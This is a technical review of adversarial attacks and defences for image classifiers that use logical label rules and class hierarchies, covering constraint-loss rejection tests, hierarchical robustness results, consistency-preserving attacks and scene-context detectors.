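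A network can even satisfy the rules throughout training while learning the wrong meanings for its labels. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an example with four outputs that should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require the first and last outputs to add up to 3, and the middle two as well. Eight one-to-one assignments of digits satisfy both rules, but only one is intended. The four rules about cats and motorbikes have a similar symmetry. A network that swapped *cat* with *motorbike* and *animal* with *vehicle* on every image would never break a rule, and only labelled examples could reveal the mistake.

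### The missing warning sign

In the worked example, the raw scores give the admissible vectors a combined probability Z of 0.10, compared with 0.89 for the clean motorbike. A rejection test could use that difference, but dividing by Z removes it from the output.

A developer could record Z before the division, but training through the layer does nothing to keep Z high on clean images, because the loss depends only on how probable admissible vectors are relative to one another. In the version Ahmed and colleagues used for hierarchies, a single circuit represents both the probabilities and the rules, so there is no separate Z to record.

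The maximum rule can also make contradictions among the raw scores common on clean data. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz trained a small network on points in a plane, with one class included in another. When the subclass lay apart from the rest of its superclass, the network gave every point in the subclass a lower raw score for the superclass than for the subclass, which the maximum rule then corrected. When the two regions partly overlapped, this happened for 85% of the points in the subclass. A detector that checked the raw scores for such contradictions would therefore raise false alarms.

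### How one error spreads to other labels

Teso (2019), in *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?*, argues that a hard rule can carry an error from an attacked output to one the attacker never touched. His example has two images of handwritten digits between 1 and 4, and a rule that the digits add to 5. The images show a 1 and a 4. For the first image, the network gives a probability of 0.9 to 1 and 0.1 to 2. The second image is hard to read, and the network gives each of the four digits a probability of about 0.25, with 4 very slightly ahead.

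On the clean images, the classifier predicts the correct pair, (1, 4), with or without the rule, but the rule raises its probability from about 0.23 to 0.9. An attacker then perturbs the first image so that its probabilities become 0.1 for the digit 1 and 0.9 for the digit 2. Without the rule, the classifier now predicts (2, 4), which contains one error. With the rule, it can only predict pairs that add up to 5, so it predicts (2, 3) with probability 0.9. Both digits are now wrong, although the second image is unchanged and the rule is true.

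Teso concludes that the whole model needs to be robust, including the part that applies the rules, because an attack can enter through any network left unprotected. He adds that an attacker who knows the rules might use them to reach a chosen output with a smaller perturbation.

The paper is a short theoretical note that assumes the effect of the perturbation instead of computing a perturbation, and it reports no experiments. The result also depends on the second image being nearly unreadable. After the attack, the classifier ranks (2, 3) above (1, 4) only if 0.9 times the probability of 3 exceeds 0.1 times the probability of 4. If the second network gave 4 more than nine times the probability of 3, the same rule would correct the attacked digit. The rule therefore spreads both errors and corrections from confident outputs to uncertain ones. An attacker who can produce very confident errors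 has the advantage unless several independent outputs contradict the false one.

In a path-finding test by Ahmed and colleagues, errors clustered even without an attack. The network had to mark the route with the lowest total weight across a map of 12 by 12 cells, and the rule required the route to be unbroken. The semantic layer raised the share of perfectly marked maps from 55.0% to 78.2%, but the share of correctly marked cells fell from 97.7% to 96.3%. Imperfect maps therefore averaged about 7 wrong cells without the rule and 24 with it. Many of the wrong routes had a total weight close to the lowest, so the errors are less serious than the count suggests.

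Two-stage classifiers have a more direct weakness. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025) attacks a system in which one network sorts an image into one of eight broad categories, such as *bird* or *vehicle*, and a specialist network for that category then picks the exact class. If the attacker makes the first network choose the wrong category, the image goes to the wrong specialist, which can only pick a wrong class, even though that class is consistent with the chosen category.

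### Errors within and across superclasses

A classifier that mistakes a pine for an oak still gets the superclass *tree* right, while one that mistakes a fish for a truck is wrong at every level. In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) measured these two kinds of error separately. On CIFAR-100, 33.7% of an ordinary network's errors on clean images stayed within the right superclass, compared with 36.8% under a PGD attack that aimed for any error. Random guessing would give about 5%.

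The attack therefore made errors far more common, but the wrong predictions were no further from the true class. Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021), in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, found much the same for an adversarially trained network on 1,010 classes of living things, arranged in an eight-level tree. For each error, they counted the levels from the predicted class up to the first group that also contains the true class. The average was 3.21 levels on clean images and 3.20 under attack.

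Ma and colleagues built a stronger attack that targets each class outside an image's true superclass in turn until one succeeds. The ordinary CIFAR-100 network still placed about 25% of images in the right superclass under the general attack, but none under this one.

The defence uses one network to choose the superclass and a separate network for each superclass to choose among its members, then multiplies the two probabilities. The table compares this design with a single network for perturbations up to 8/255 in L∞. "Withstood" is the percentage of images on which the targeted attack failed.

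| Dataset and training | Withstood: single | Withstood: split | Clean accuracy: single | Clean accuracy: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.9 | 92.2 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 72.0 | 79.5 | 84.3 | 79.8 |
| 25 classes of CIFAR-100, ordinary | 0.0 | 0.1 | 72.8 | 67.1 |
| 25 classes of CIFAR-100, adversarial | 42.2 | 52.3 | 62.0 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 0.0 | 3.3 | 73.2 | 63.5 |
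| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 24.0 | 24.4 | 58.6 | 48.5 |

Without adversarial training, the hierarchical structure protects practically nothing. Even its 3.3% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 fell to zero when Ma and colleagues attacked the superclass network directly. Combined with adversarial training, the split design helps noticeably on the two smaller label sets. On the full CIFAR-100, the gain is 0.4 points, or four of the 1,000 test images, though Ma and colleagues call it significant. The design also lowers clean accuracy by ten points and uses about four times as many parameters.

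Ma and colleagues also tried keeping a single network and adding a loss term for superclass errors during adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this raised superclass accuracy under the general attack from 84.1% to 87.4%. But the share of images that withstood the targeted attack fell from 77.4% to 22.3%, a drop that testing with only the general attack would not have shown.

Jeanneret and colleagues had more success by changing the order of training. They trained their network on the broadest groups of classes first and then worked down the tree, with adversarial training at each stage. Averaged over their attacks, this raised accuracy by 1.85 points and brought errors 0.17 levels closer to the true class. Attacks aimed at closely related classes reduced accuracy most, while attacks aimed at a higher group produced the most distant errors but succeeded least often.

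On ordinary images too, a hierarchical design may change the kind of errors a classifier makes more than the number. *H²EDL* (2026) reports that 46.2% of its classifier's errors on a set of aircraft photographs still name the right manufacturer, compared with 38.9% for a flat classifier with nearly the same accuracy.

A classifier that is robust at one level of a class hierarchy may not be robust at another. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions of the classes. Earlier defences trained CLIP only against attacks on the finest classes. The resulting models did poorly when Dong and colleagues attacked the superclasses one level up, and these attacks often caused errors on the finest classes too. Their method trains against attacks on several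 levels at once, and they report that it outperforms the earlier defences on 15 datasets.

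## Rejecting images whose predicted labels break the rules

Melacci and colleagues also use the constraint loss after training. They compute it for every new image, and their classifier rejects the image if the loss exceeds a threshold τ. This test uses only scores the network has already produced, so in a multi-label classifier it needs no extra training and very little computation. A developer can add it to a network trained without the rules.

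### Choosing the threshold

With τ set at 0.3, the system accepts two of the three predictions from the worked example. The clean motorbike has a summed penalty of 0.11 and passes. The careless attack has a summed penalty of 0.91, so the system rejects the image. The consistent wrong answer has a summed penalty of 0.23, so the system accepts it and labels the motorbike a cat.

A threshold of 0.2 would reject that last prediction too, but not a more confident version of it, whose sum can be as low as the clean motorbike's. The test also rejects some unattacked images, because uncertain predictions can have a high constraint loss even without an attack.

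Melacci and colleagues set τ so that the system rejects about 10% of validation images, which come from the same source as the training images but aren't used to fit the network. That is a high rate for a system that mostly handles ordinary images. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, 2023), a thesis by one of the co-authors, uses the same 10% for detectors that look for unusual activity in a network's inner layers.

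On ANIMALS, Melacci and colleagues also multiplied and divided the threshold τ by powers of ten. Very low values made the system reject many clean images, while very high values let adversarial images through. They considered the value chosen on the validation images a reasonable compromise, but warned that it depends on the quality of those images.

### Why some rules need more weight

A rule with a weight of 1 can add at most 1 to the constraint loss, so badly breaking one rule may not be enough to get an image rejected if clean images already break the rules a little. On CIFAR-100, clean test images had an average constraint loss of 1.04 in the networks where only the last layer was trained with the rules. For these networks, a threshold that accepts nine clean images in ten is probably above 1.

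This matters most when an attack switches labels off, because then only a rule that requires some label to be present is clearly violated. Melacci and colleagues kept the training weight of 10 for the rule that makes the network choose among the main labels. In the four-label example, the same weight would raise the covering rule's penalty for predicting no labels from 0.92 to 9.2, above almost any sensible threshold.

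They also suggest giving each rule its own threshold, with stricter thresholds for the most important rules. The defence would then judge a serious violation of one rule separately from small violations of many others.

### When related labels move together

The test works only if an attack makes the labels disagree. Melacci and colleagues call the outputs of a network "strongly paired" if they agree about as well near the training data as on it. Their definition compares two averages:

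ζ(H, L) = | average constraint loss on H − average constraint loss on L |

L is the set of training images, and H is a set of points spread evenly around the region where such images lie. The outputs are strongly paired when ζ is close to zero. Suppose a network always raises its *cat* and *animal* outputs together, on both photographs and noise. An attack that adds the label *cat* then also adds *animal*, so checking the hierarchy rule doesn't reveal the attack.

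Hard enforcement is the extreme case of pairing. Soft training allows the loss to rise away from the training images, and Melacci and colleagues describe two ways this can help reject perturbed images. In the one they consider more likely, the network still predicts labels confidently far from its training data, and the regions for different labels overlap in contradictory ways. In the other, each label's region fits tightly around the data, so a perturbed image easily lands where the network predicts no label, which breaks the covering rule.

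In CIFAR-100 images that had fooled the classifier, Melacci and colleagues often found high scores for both a wrong superclass and a class belonging to it. The rules for this dataset only assign each class to one superclass, so two matching labels are enough to make a wrong answer consistent. Detection worked better on average on ANIMALS and PASCAL-Part, where the rules connect more labels.

The definition is of limited use to a developer. It is hard to evaluate before training, and it averages over a neighbourhood, while an attacker needs only one point where the labels agree on a wrong answer. ζ can also be close to zero because a network breaks the rules equally often everywhere, which makes the test just as useless.

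### Hidden labels for single-label classifiers

Single-label classifiers can also use the test if they predict auxiliary labels. On ANIMALS, the network gives the user one of seven species, such as *albatross* or *zebra*. It also scores 26 auxiliary labels, including *bird*, *hoofs* and *good flier*, which only the rejection test uses.

In one example from Melacci and colleagues, an attacker who ignores the rules makes the classifier label an albatross as an ostrich. The constraint loss rises during the attack and ends above the threshold, so the system rejects the image. Under one rule, a bird that flies well is an albatross. If, for illustration, *bird* stays at 0.95 and *good flier* at 0.9 while *albatross* drops to 0.1, this rule alone adds 0.95 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.77 to the loss. The contradiction comes from the low *albatross* score rather than the false *ostrich* label, because none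 of the implications has *ostrich* as a premise.

The test takes more work with hidden labels because the network has to learn them just for the defence, whereas a multi-label classifier predicts the related labels anyway. For a hierarchy like that of CIFAR-100, a lookup table can supply the superclass of every labelled image, but someone has to look at each picture to label parts that may or may not be in view.

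Hiding the labels also keeps information from an attacker who can only submit images and read the answers. The rules are harder to keep secret. Melacci and colleagues expect that attackers will often not have them, but leave open how difficult they would be to infer. It may not be difficult for everyday categories, since anyone can guess that an animal classifier treats an albatross as a bird.

### How refusals count in the results

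Melacci and colleagues count a refusal as correct if the image has been perturbed and as an error if it is clean. Accuracy under attack is therefore the share of perturbed images that the system either labels correctly or refuses, and it can be higher than accuracy on clean images.

The effect is easiest to see with the Square attack, which hardly works here. Square searches at random for a harmful perturbation, and the attacker ran it on a substitute network. The table gives the accuracy on the main labels, in percent, for networks trained with the rules and retrained in their last convolutional layer.

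| Dataset | Clean, no rejection | Clean, with rejection | Square, no rejection | Square, with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMALS | 99.1 | 93.2 | 98.9 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 61.0 | 67.1 |

The attack changes accuracy by a point or less without rejection, but with rejection, accuracy appears to rise by 6.7 points on ANIMALS and 10.4 on CIFAR-100. Most of this rise comes from the change in scoring. The system already rejected some clean images, and those same rejections count as successes once the images are perturbed.

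In the CIFAR-100 row, rejection lowers the score on clean images by 3.3 points, because it turns correct answers into errors. Under the nearly harmless attack, it raises the score by 6.1 points by rejecting images that the network would have labelled wrongly. If the attack leaves the rejections roughly unchanged, these figures suggest that about two thirds of the rejected images would have been labelled wrongly anyway. The test therefore catches ordinary mistakes, which is useful but does not protect against an attacker.

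A system that refused every image would score 100% under attack and 0% on clean images, so neither figure means much without the other. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) attribute a stricter measure to Tramèr. It counts an image as a success only if the system labels the clean version correctly and, for every perturbation up to ε, either answers correctly or refuses. This score can't exceed clean accuracy, so the ANIMALS network in the table could score at most 93.2%.

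### Attackers who want a refusal

Even the stricter measure has no penalty for refusing a perturbed image. Chen and colleagues object that refusals often cause problems. If the classifier in a self-driving car refuses a perturbed speed limit sign, a person may have to set the speed. An attacker who wants to interrupt a service may only need to cause refusals.

Their main example is CCAT, a defence that refuses images on which the network is not confident. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, with perturbations of up to 0.4 in L∞, CCAT refused only 1.82% of clean images and scored 75.50% on the combined measure. But for 99.30% of the test images, it also refused a version of the image perturbed by no more than 0.02, or about 5 of 255 brightness steps, which is far too small a change to matter to a person.

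The rejection test for label rules has the same weakness. Suppose the threshold is still 0.3 and an attacker starts with the clean motorbike, whose scores are (0.03, 0.03, 0.95, 0.95). Raising *animal* from 0.03 to 0.25 and leaving the other scores unchanged brings the summed penalty to 0.31. The system then refuses the image, although *animal* is still well below 0.5 and all four predicted labels are correct. Melacci and colleagues count such a refusal as a success for the defence. None of the attacks in their experiments is designed to cause refusals, so the results do not show how easy it is to cause them. It should be easier when the rules are more sensitive to a single changed label.

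Chen and colleagues propose reporting a curve instead of a single figure. The evaluator picks a fraction α between 0 and 1 and counts a refusal as an error if the perturbation is no larger than αε. At α = 0, the only refusals counted as errors are those of clean images, which gives the combined measure. At α = 1, every refusal counts as an error, so rejection earns no credit. They reason that a good system should still recognise a slightly altered image but may reasonably refuse a heavily altered one.

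They also prove a guarantee for any two-class classifier that rejects images within a chosen margin of its decision boundary, where its answer would change. At α = 0, a suitable margin keeps its error rate against perturbations of size ε no higher than its error rate without rejection against perturbations half as large. This guaranteed advantage shrinks to zero as α approaches 1.

### Checking whether the objects in a scene fit together

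Related detectors apply the same idea to whole scenes. A stop sign usually stands at a junction, near a zebra crossing or a street name. If an object detector reports a speed limit sign there, the label may be wrong. Unlike the rule "a cat is an animal", such a regularity has exceptions, and the system learns it from pictures rather than from an expert.

*Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) introduces a detector of this kind called SCEME. It works on top of Faster R-CNN, an object detector that proposes regions of the image and then classifies each one. SCEME connects every region to all the others and to the whole scene. For each region it forms a "context profile", which combines the region's own features with a record of how information from the rest of the picture modified them.

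Li and colleagues then train an auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, for each class of object. The one for speed limit signs is trained only on the profiles of clean speed limit signs, so it reconstructs those well and others badly. When Faster R-CNN classifies a region, SCEME passes the region's profile to the auto-encoder for the predicted class. If the reconstruction error is above a threshold, SCEME marks the region as perturbed.

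Li and colleagues measured detection by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen perturbed region gets a higher error than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. SCEME scored between 0.869 and 0.989 across six attacks and two collections of photographs, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO. The next table compares it with simpler detectors on digital perturbations that make an object look like a different one.

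| What the detector uses | PASCAL VOC | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Which objects tend to occur together | 0.675 | 0.605 |
| The region's own features | 0.866 | 0.901 |
| Full context profile (SCEME) | 0.938 | 0.959 |

The first row, which is closest to a check on labels, does poorly. Most of SCEME's success comes from the region's own features, although these already reflect some of the surroundings. The rest of the scene helps most when false alarms have to be rare. On 1,000 perturbed stop signs, the full profile detected 54% at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, compared with 33% for the region's features alone. At a false alarm rate of 10%, they detected 93% and 91%.

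SCEME has to be retrained whenever the object detector changes. In later work from the same group, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) avoid this by using only the detector's output. Their paper, *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*, turns the detected objects and their rough positions into a kind of sentence. They hide one object at a time and use a language model to predict it from the others. If the prediction disagrees with the detector's output, they treat the image as suspect. The ROC-AUC was above 0.72 in most cases, which they put at about 5% below SCEME.

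The attacks in these tests tried to fool the object detector but not the consistency check. *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021), from the same group, then tested SCEME against attacks designed to fool both. The detection threshold was set so that SCEME raised a false alarm on 10% of clean images. Among attacks that changed an object's class, the share that escaped detection rose from 19.92% to 90.51% on PASCAL VOC and from 11.89% to 83.67% on MS COCO. Fewer of the new attacks changed the object's class, 88.63% instead of 97.02% on PASCAL VOC. Even so, the share of all attacks on that dataset that both changed the class and escaped detection rose from about 19% to 80%.

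Keeping the details of the check secret did not help much. In a second test on PASCAL VOC, the attacker knew how SCEME works but had neither its parameters nor its training data, and so developed attacks on a copy trained with other images. Of the successful attacks, 92.34% still escaped detection. Scenes with more objects were harder to attack, probably because more objects had to be consistent with one another. This gives some support to the idea that richer relations make attacks more difficult, although such attacks were still not rare.

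*Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022) did not query the target system at all. Attacks that changed several objects in a consistent way fooled context-aware detectors significantly more often than attacks that ignored the context.

In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) use newer models for consistency checks. They compare an image with many general text prompts and record how strongly the model responds to each. A small classifier then detects unusual relations among the responses, and responses that change when the image is slightly altered. The detector performs best on the kinds of attack it was trained on, whereas the rejection test of Melacci and colleagues needs no attacked images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also test the detector against attackers who know about it, and describe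 its signal as complementary.

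## Attacks that keep the predicted labels consistent

An attacker can avoid rejection by changing the related labels too, so that no contradiction remains. Several papers describe how to compute such attacks and how often they succeed.

### Choosing which labels to change

An attacker has to decide what should happen to every label of a multi-label classifier, whereas fooling a single-label classifier with a softmax layer only requires raising one score.

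Earlier attackers used this freedom to hide every label in an image or to change as many labels as possible, as Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024) describe in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*. *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (2024) studies attacks that make a classifier return many labels at once. In the example with cats and motorbikes, hiding every label would break the covering rule, and showing every label would break the exclusion rule.

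A targeted attack flips a chosen set of labels, and usually has one of two objectives. A flip-only attack maximises the classifier's error on the chosen labels and ignores the rest. A flip-and-hold attack also penalises error on the other labels, to keep them unchanged. This produces contradictions when the held labels are related to the flipped ones. For example, an attacker who removes *bicycle* and holds *vehicle* may leave an image labelled as a vehicle but not as any known kind of vehicle.

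Large sets of labels are harder to control because changing some outputs of a multi-label network can change others unpredictably, as Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *JMA*. Their attack treats the network as linear near the image, computes the smallest perturbation that should produce the desired labels, and repeats the calculation if necessary. It could change up to 10 of 20 labels as intended, which they say no earlier attack could do.

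### Adding the constraint loss to the attack

Melacci and colleagues call their attack MKA, for multi-label knowledge-driven adversarial attack. It uses the network's raw scores, because the sigmoid is almost flat near 0 and 1 and gives the attacker little gradient there. The attacker finds the true label with the lowest raw score, z_p, and the false label with the highest, z_n. These are the labels closest to flipping. The attacker then minimises

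max(z_p, −κ) − min(z_n, κ) + α · constraint loss

while keeping the L2 norm of the perturbation below ε. The first term pushes the weakest true label down, and the second pushes the strongest false label up. The number κ limits how far each push counts. With κ = 2, lowering a true label brings no further gain once its sigmoid score is below 0.12, and raising a false label brings none above 0.88. The attacker then moves on to the next label, so a single run can flip several. Melacci and colleagues found this more effective than attacking all the labels together.

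The weight α determines whether the attacker takes the rules into account. It is zero for the black-box attacker, who doesn't know them. For the white-box attacker it is 0.1 on ANIMALS and 1 on PASCAL-Part. In the experiments, the first two terms apply only to the main labels, so the attacker deliberately changes auxiliary labels only through the constraint loss.

Suppose the attacker perturbs the motorbike picture from the earlier examples, with *cat* and *motorbike* as the main labels. The careless attack and the consistent wrong answer both have *cat* at 0.9 and *motorbike* at 0.1 or lower. With κ = 2, the first two terms add up to their minimum of −4 in both cases, so the totals can differ only through the constraint loss, which is 0.91 for the careless attack and 0.23 for the consistent answer. With α = 0.1, the totals are −3.91 and −3.98, so the attacker prefers the consistent answer.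 With α = 0, the totals are equal, and the objective gives the attacker no reason to adjust *animal* or *vehicle*.

The system rejected the black-box attack that changed the prediction for an albatross image to *ostrich*. Melacci and colleagues also show a white-box version, which starts by making the same change, and the constraint loss rises. In later steps the loss falls below the threshold, so the system accepts the image. The limit κ would explain this order, because once the main labels have moved far enough, the attacker can improve the objective only by removing contradictions. Both perturbations were essentially invisible.

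The ANIMALS rules are easy for the attacker to satisfy in this case. In the earlier calculation, the rule that a bird that flies well is an albatross added 0.77 to the constraint loss. Lowering *good flier* from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces this to 0.09. The classifier can still predict that the bird flies and has short legs, because the rules only link attributes to the species they imply, not the reverse.

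An attacker may also produce consistent wrong labels without knowing the rules. Melacci and colleagues tested APGD-CE, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. On ANIMALS, some of its images produced the most confident errors of any attack, with predictions that hardly broke the rules. The researchers found no attacked images with a moderate error and a constraint loss close to zero. This resembles the albatross example, where the contradictions appeared partway through the attack and then disappeared.

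### Following a hierarchy to the related labels

MKA discourages contradictions with a penalty. In *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency*, Mahmood and Elhamifar instead work out in advance which labels have to change. They find each label's broader terms in WordNet and use them to connect the labels in a tree. If a label has several possible parents, they keep the one closest in meaning.

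The paper's check counts a prediction as consistent if every parent label that is present has at least one child present. This covering rule for each branch of the tree is stricter than the four rules about cats and motorbikes, which allow an animal that is none of the named kinds. Some of the paper's examples also treat a bicycle label without the wheeled-vehicle label as suspicious, although the formal definition omits that case. The tree has no exclusion rules and doesn't require any label to be present, so predictions with all labels absent or all labels present pass the check.

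The check can be local, covering only the part of the tree around the attacked label, or global, covering the whole tree.

The paper's main example is a picture of a person and a bicycle. The classifier correctly predicts *bicycle*, its parent *wheeled vehicle*, and that label's parent *vehicle*, as well as *person*. A flip-only attack removes *bicycle*, but as long as the perturbation is smaller than 0.175, *wheeled vehicle* and *vehicle* remain without any child. Above 0.125, the attack also changes *person*, which causes a contradiction in another branch of the tree. Only at 0.225, the largest size in the example, does that second contradiction disappear. (These perturbations are far larger than the 0.004 used in the paper's main tests.)

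To avoid such contradictions, the attacker extends the set of labels to change in two directions:

- **Down the tree.** Each child that is present must go, unless another of its parents is still present. The attacker then does the same for that child's own children.
- **Up the tree.** Each parent must go, unless another of its children is still present. The attacker continues upwards until no more labels need to change.

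In the bicycle picture, *bicycle* has no children, so the attacker can remove it without removing any labels below it. Its parent *wheeled vehicle* then has no child present and must also be removed, as must *vehicle* for the same reason. The attacker therefore has to remove three labels and leave *person* unchanged. If the picture also contained a car, *wheeled vehicle* would still have the child *motor vehicle* present, and the attacker would only need to remove *bicycle*. A picture with more objects can therefore need fewer changes, at least under a rule that only requires some child to be present.

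### How often the extended attack passes the check

Mahmood and Elhamifar tested the attacks on two collections of photographs, PASCAL-VOC and NUS-WIDE. Adding broader terms from WordNet increased the number of labels from 20 to 35 in PASCAL-VOC and from 80 to 116 in NUS-WIDE. The first of their three recognition models had a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label, the second was trained with a loss function designed for rare labels, and the third, ML-GCN, explicitly learned relations between labels. For each image, they tried to remove one or two of the labels that the model predicted.

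The table shows what percentage of successful attacks on ML-GCN the two checks detected. Each attack targeted one label with a perturbation of at most 0.004 in L∞, or about one of 255 brightness steps. All four attacks removed the target label from at least 97.7% of images.

| Attack | PASCAL-VOC, local check | PASCAL-VOC, global check | NUS-WIDE, local check | NUS-WIDE, global check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
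| Flip the target only | 37.3 | 71.9 | 44.1 | 95.2 |
| Flip the target, hold all other labels | 94.9 | 94.9 | 84.2 | 84.2 |
| Flip the extended set only | 4.4 | 45.0 | 19.3 | 84.3 |
| Flip the extended set, hold all other labels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On PASCAL-VOC, an attack on one label is easy to detect if it holds all other labels fixed, because its parent labels stay on without a child label. Extending the set removes most contradictions near the target, but the attack can still disturb labels elsewhere. In one picture, an attack on *boat* turned off *person* and left *organism* on. Only the combination of extending the set and holding the rest fixed avoided detection completely. It also did so on the other two models, where it removed the target label from between 93.3% and 99.1% of images.

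These detection rates cover only successfully attacked images, so they don't show how often the check would flag ordinary ones. The zeros in the last row suggest that it would rarely do so here, because an attack that leaves unrelated labels unchanged would preserve any contradiction already among them.

### When the held labels resist the attack

Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024) show that when the objective holds other labels fixed, the gradient for flipping the chosen labels often points almost directly against the gradient for keeping the others. They suspect this happens because the network has learned correlations between labels that tend to appear together. The problem grows with the number of labels, because the term for the held labels also grows.

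Their solution is a projection. Let g be the gradient of the error on the labels to be held. From each step, the attacker removes the part that points along g:

projected step = step − (g · step / ‖g‖²) · g

To a first approximation, the step left after the projection does not change the error on the held labels. Suppose an image has only two pixels, the direction (0.3, 1) raises the error on the target labels fastest, and g, the direction that raises the error on the held labels fastest, is (0, 2). Subtracting g, as the combined objective does, gives (0.3, −1). This step makes the held labels more certain, but it lowers the error on the target labels, which the attack is trying to raise. The projection gives (0.3, 0), which raises the error on the target labels without affecting the held labels.

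The next table gives the range, in percent of images, across both photograph collections and three models (ML-GCN, a model with a loss for rare labels, and the newer ML-Decoder). Each attack targeted one label and used a perturbation of up to 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness steps.

| Attack | Flips the target | Flips the target consistently |
|---|---|---|
| Flip only | 98.8–100 | 43.5–75.5 |
| Flip and hold | 73.6–100 | 27.4–68.9 |
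| Extended set with projection | 95.1–100 | 84.9–99.4 |

The first row shows that even attacks that ignored the hierarchy gave consistent predictions more than half the time in four of the six cases. This is a problem for defences that rely on attacks leaving related labels unchanged. Mahmood and Elhamifar attribute the consistency to positive correlations between related labels, which the flip-only attack exploits although it isn't designed to. The result supports Dankworth and Schwalbe's suspicion that ordinary attacks often suppress related labels together.

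Larger perturbations may make such accidental consistency more common. On PASCAL-VOC with ML-GCN, 28.1% of flip-only attacks succeeded and passed the global check at 0.004 in the 2022 tests, while 75.5% succeeded with consistent labels at 0.01 in the 2024 tests. The optimisation methods also differed, so perturbation size may not explain the whole gap. In the bicycle picture, however, the parents of *bicycle* also disappeared once the perturbation was large enough.

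OpenImages has 9,600 labels, which makes it a harder test of an attack's control over the labels. Mahmood and Elhamifar allowed perturbations of up to 0.05 and up to five target labels. The flip-and-hold attack became much less successful as the number of targets grew. With five targets, successful flip-only attacks changed 0.87% of the unrelated labels, or roughly 80, while the projected attack changed 0.06%, or about six.

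The projected attack also transferred better between models than the other attacks. Mahmood and Elhamifar computed perturbations on one PASCAL-VOC model, scaled them up to 0.1, and tried them on the others. The projected attack had the highest success rates both with and without the consistency requirement, so an attacker may not need access to the target network's gradients. However, 0.1 is about 25 brightness steps, and the test used only images that had already fooled the first model.

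In *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations*, Mahmood and Elhamifar (2025) learn one perturbation per label that works across many images. An attacker can add these perturbations together to attack any combination of those labels, without a separate calculation for each combination. The objective is designed to keep all other labels fixed but contains no label hierarchy, so it doesn't by itself prevent contradictions between parent and child labels. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* describes an attack on classifiers that first choose a broad category and then an exact class. The attack identifies the pixels most relevant to both decisions and perturbs them.

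### Whether consistency needs a larger perturbation

An attacker who has to change more labels may need a larger perturbation, which is easier to notice or may exceed the permitted size. How much larger depends on how changing the same pixels affects each of the network's labels.

The linear approximation used by Tondi and colleagues makes this easy to calculate for two labels. Suppose the raw scores for *bicycle* and *vehicle* are equally sensitive to the pixels and must fall by the same amount to flip their labels. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the scores' gradients. It is 0 if the two scores respond to unrelated changes, and near 1 if almost the same change lowers both. Flipping both labels then takes √(2/(1 + ρ)) times the L2 perturbation needed to flip *bicycle* alone. Flipping *bicycle* while keeping the *vehicle* score fixed takes 1/√(1 − ρ²) times as much.

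| ρ | Flip *bicycle*, ignore *vehicle* | Flip *bicycle*, hold *vehicle* | Flip both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.05 |

Keeping the labels consistent increases the perturbation by 41% if the labels are independent, but by only 5% if they are closely related. When they are closely related, an attacker needs a large perturbation to keep *vehicle* unchanged. A network trained on pictures in which every bicycle is also a vehicle probably learns to link the two labels, so the labels that a rule connects may be the ones that an attacker can most easily change together.

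Ma, Zheng and colleagues argue in *Multi-Label Adversarial Attack Based on Label Correlation* that earlier attacks used larger perturbations than necessary because they made too little use of the correlations between labels. They build an attack that exploits these correlations.

The experiments give mixed evidence on whether keeping the labels consistent requires a larger perturbation. The white-box attacker of Melacci and colleagues did need a larger one to get past the defence. But in the tests with the WordNet tree, a limit of about one brightness step was enough for the fully consistent attack to succeed on at least 93.3% of images. With a limit that small, any increase needed for consistency could make little difference, but these networks had not been trained against attacks, and the attacker only had to remove labels. Changing a motorbike into a cat also requires adding labels in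 another branch, and the tree contains no exclusion rules that would force the attacker to remove the old ones.

An attack's success also depends on how strictly it tries to control the labels. One attack that Mahmood and Elhamifar compared in 2024 uses linear programming to search for a perturbation that meets a stated condition for every label. With one target, it succeeded while keeping the labels consistent on only 2.4% to 6.7% of images because, they explain, the conditions can be impossible to satisfy together. When a solution did exist, it changed very few other labels.

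### Whether the rules can stay secret

Melacci and colleagues consider it an open challenge to build attacks that infer the rules, but many rules for everyday objects are already public. Melacci and colleagues took their ANIMALS rules from a published benchmark by P. H. Winston, for which they cite a 1986 book. Mahmood and Elhamifar took their hierarchies from WordNet and, for OpenImages, from the dataset's official class hierarchy. They also suggest ConceptNet, a public collection of general knowledge, as another source.

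The attacker doesn't need to know exactly which rules the defender uses either. If the rules are true of every picture, the complete and correct labels of any real ostrich photograph satisfy them all. An attacker can therefore satisfy the rules without knowing them by making the classifier give those same labels to a picture of an albatross. Such rules can't prevent this, because a rule that rejected the correct labels of a real ostrich would be wrong.

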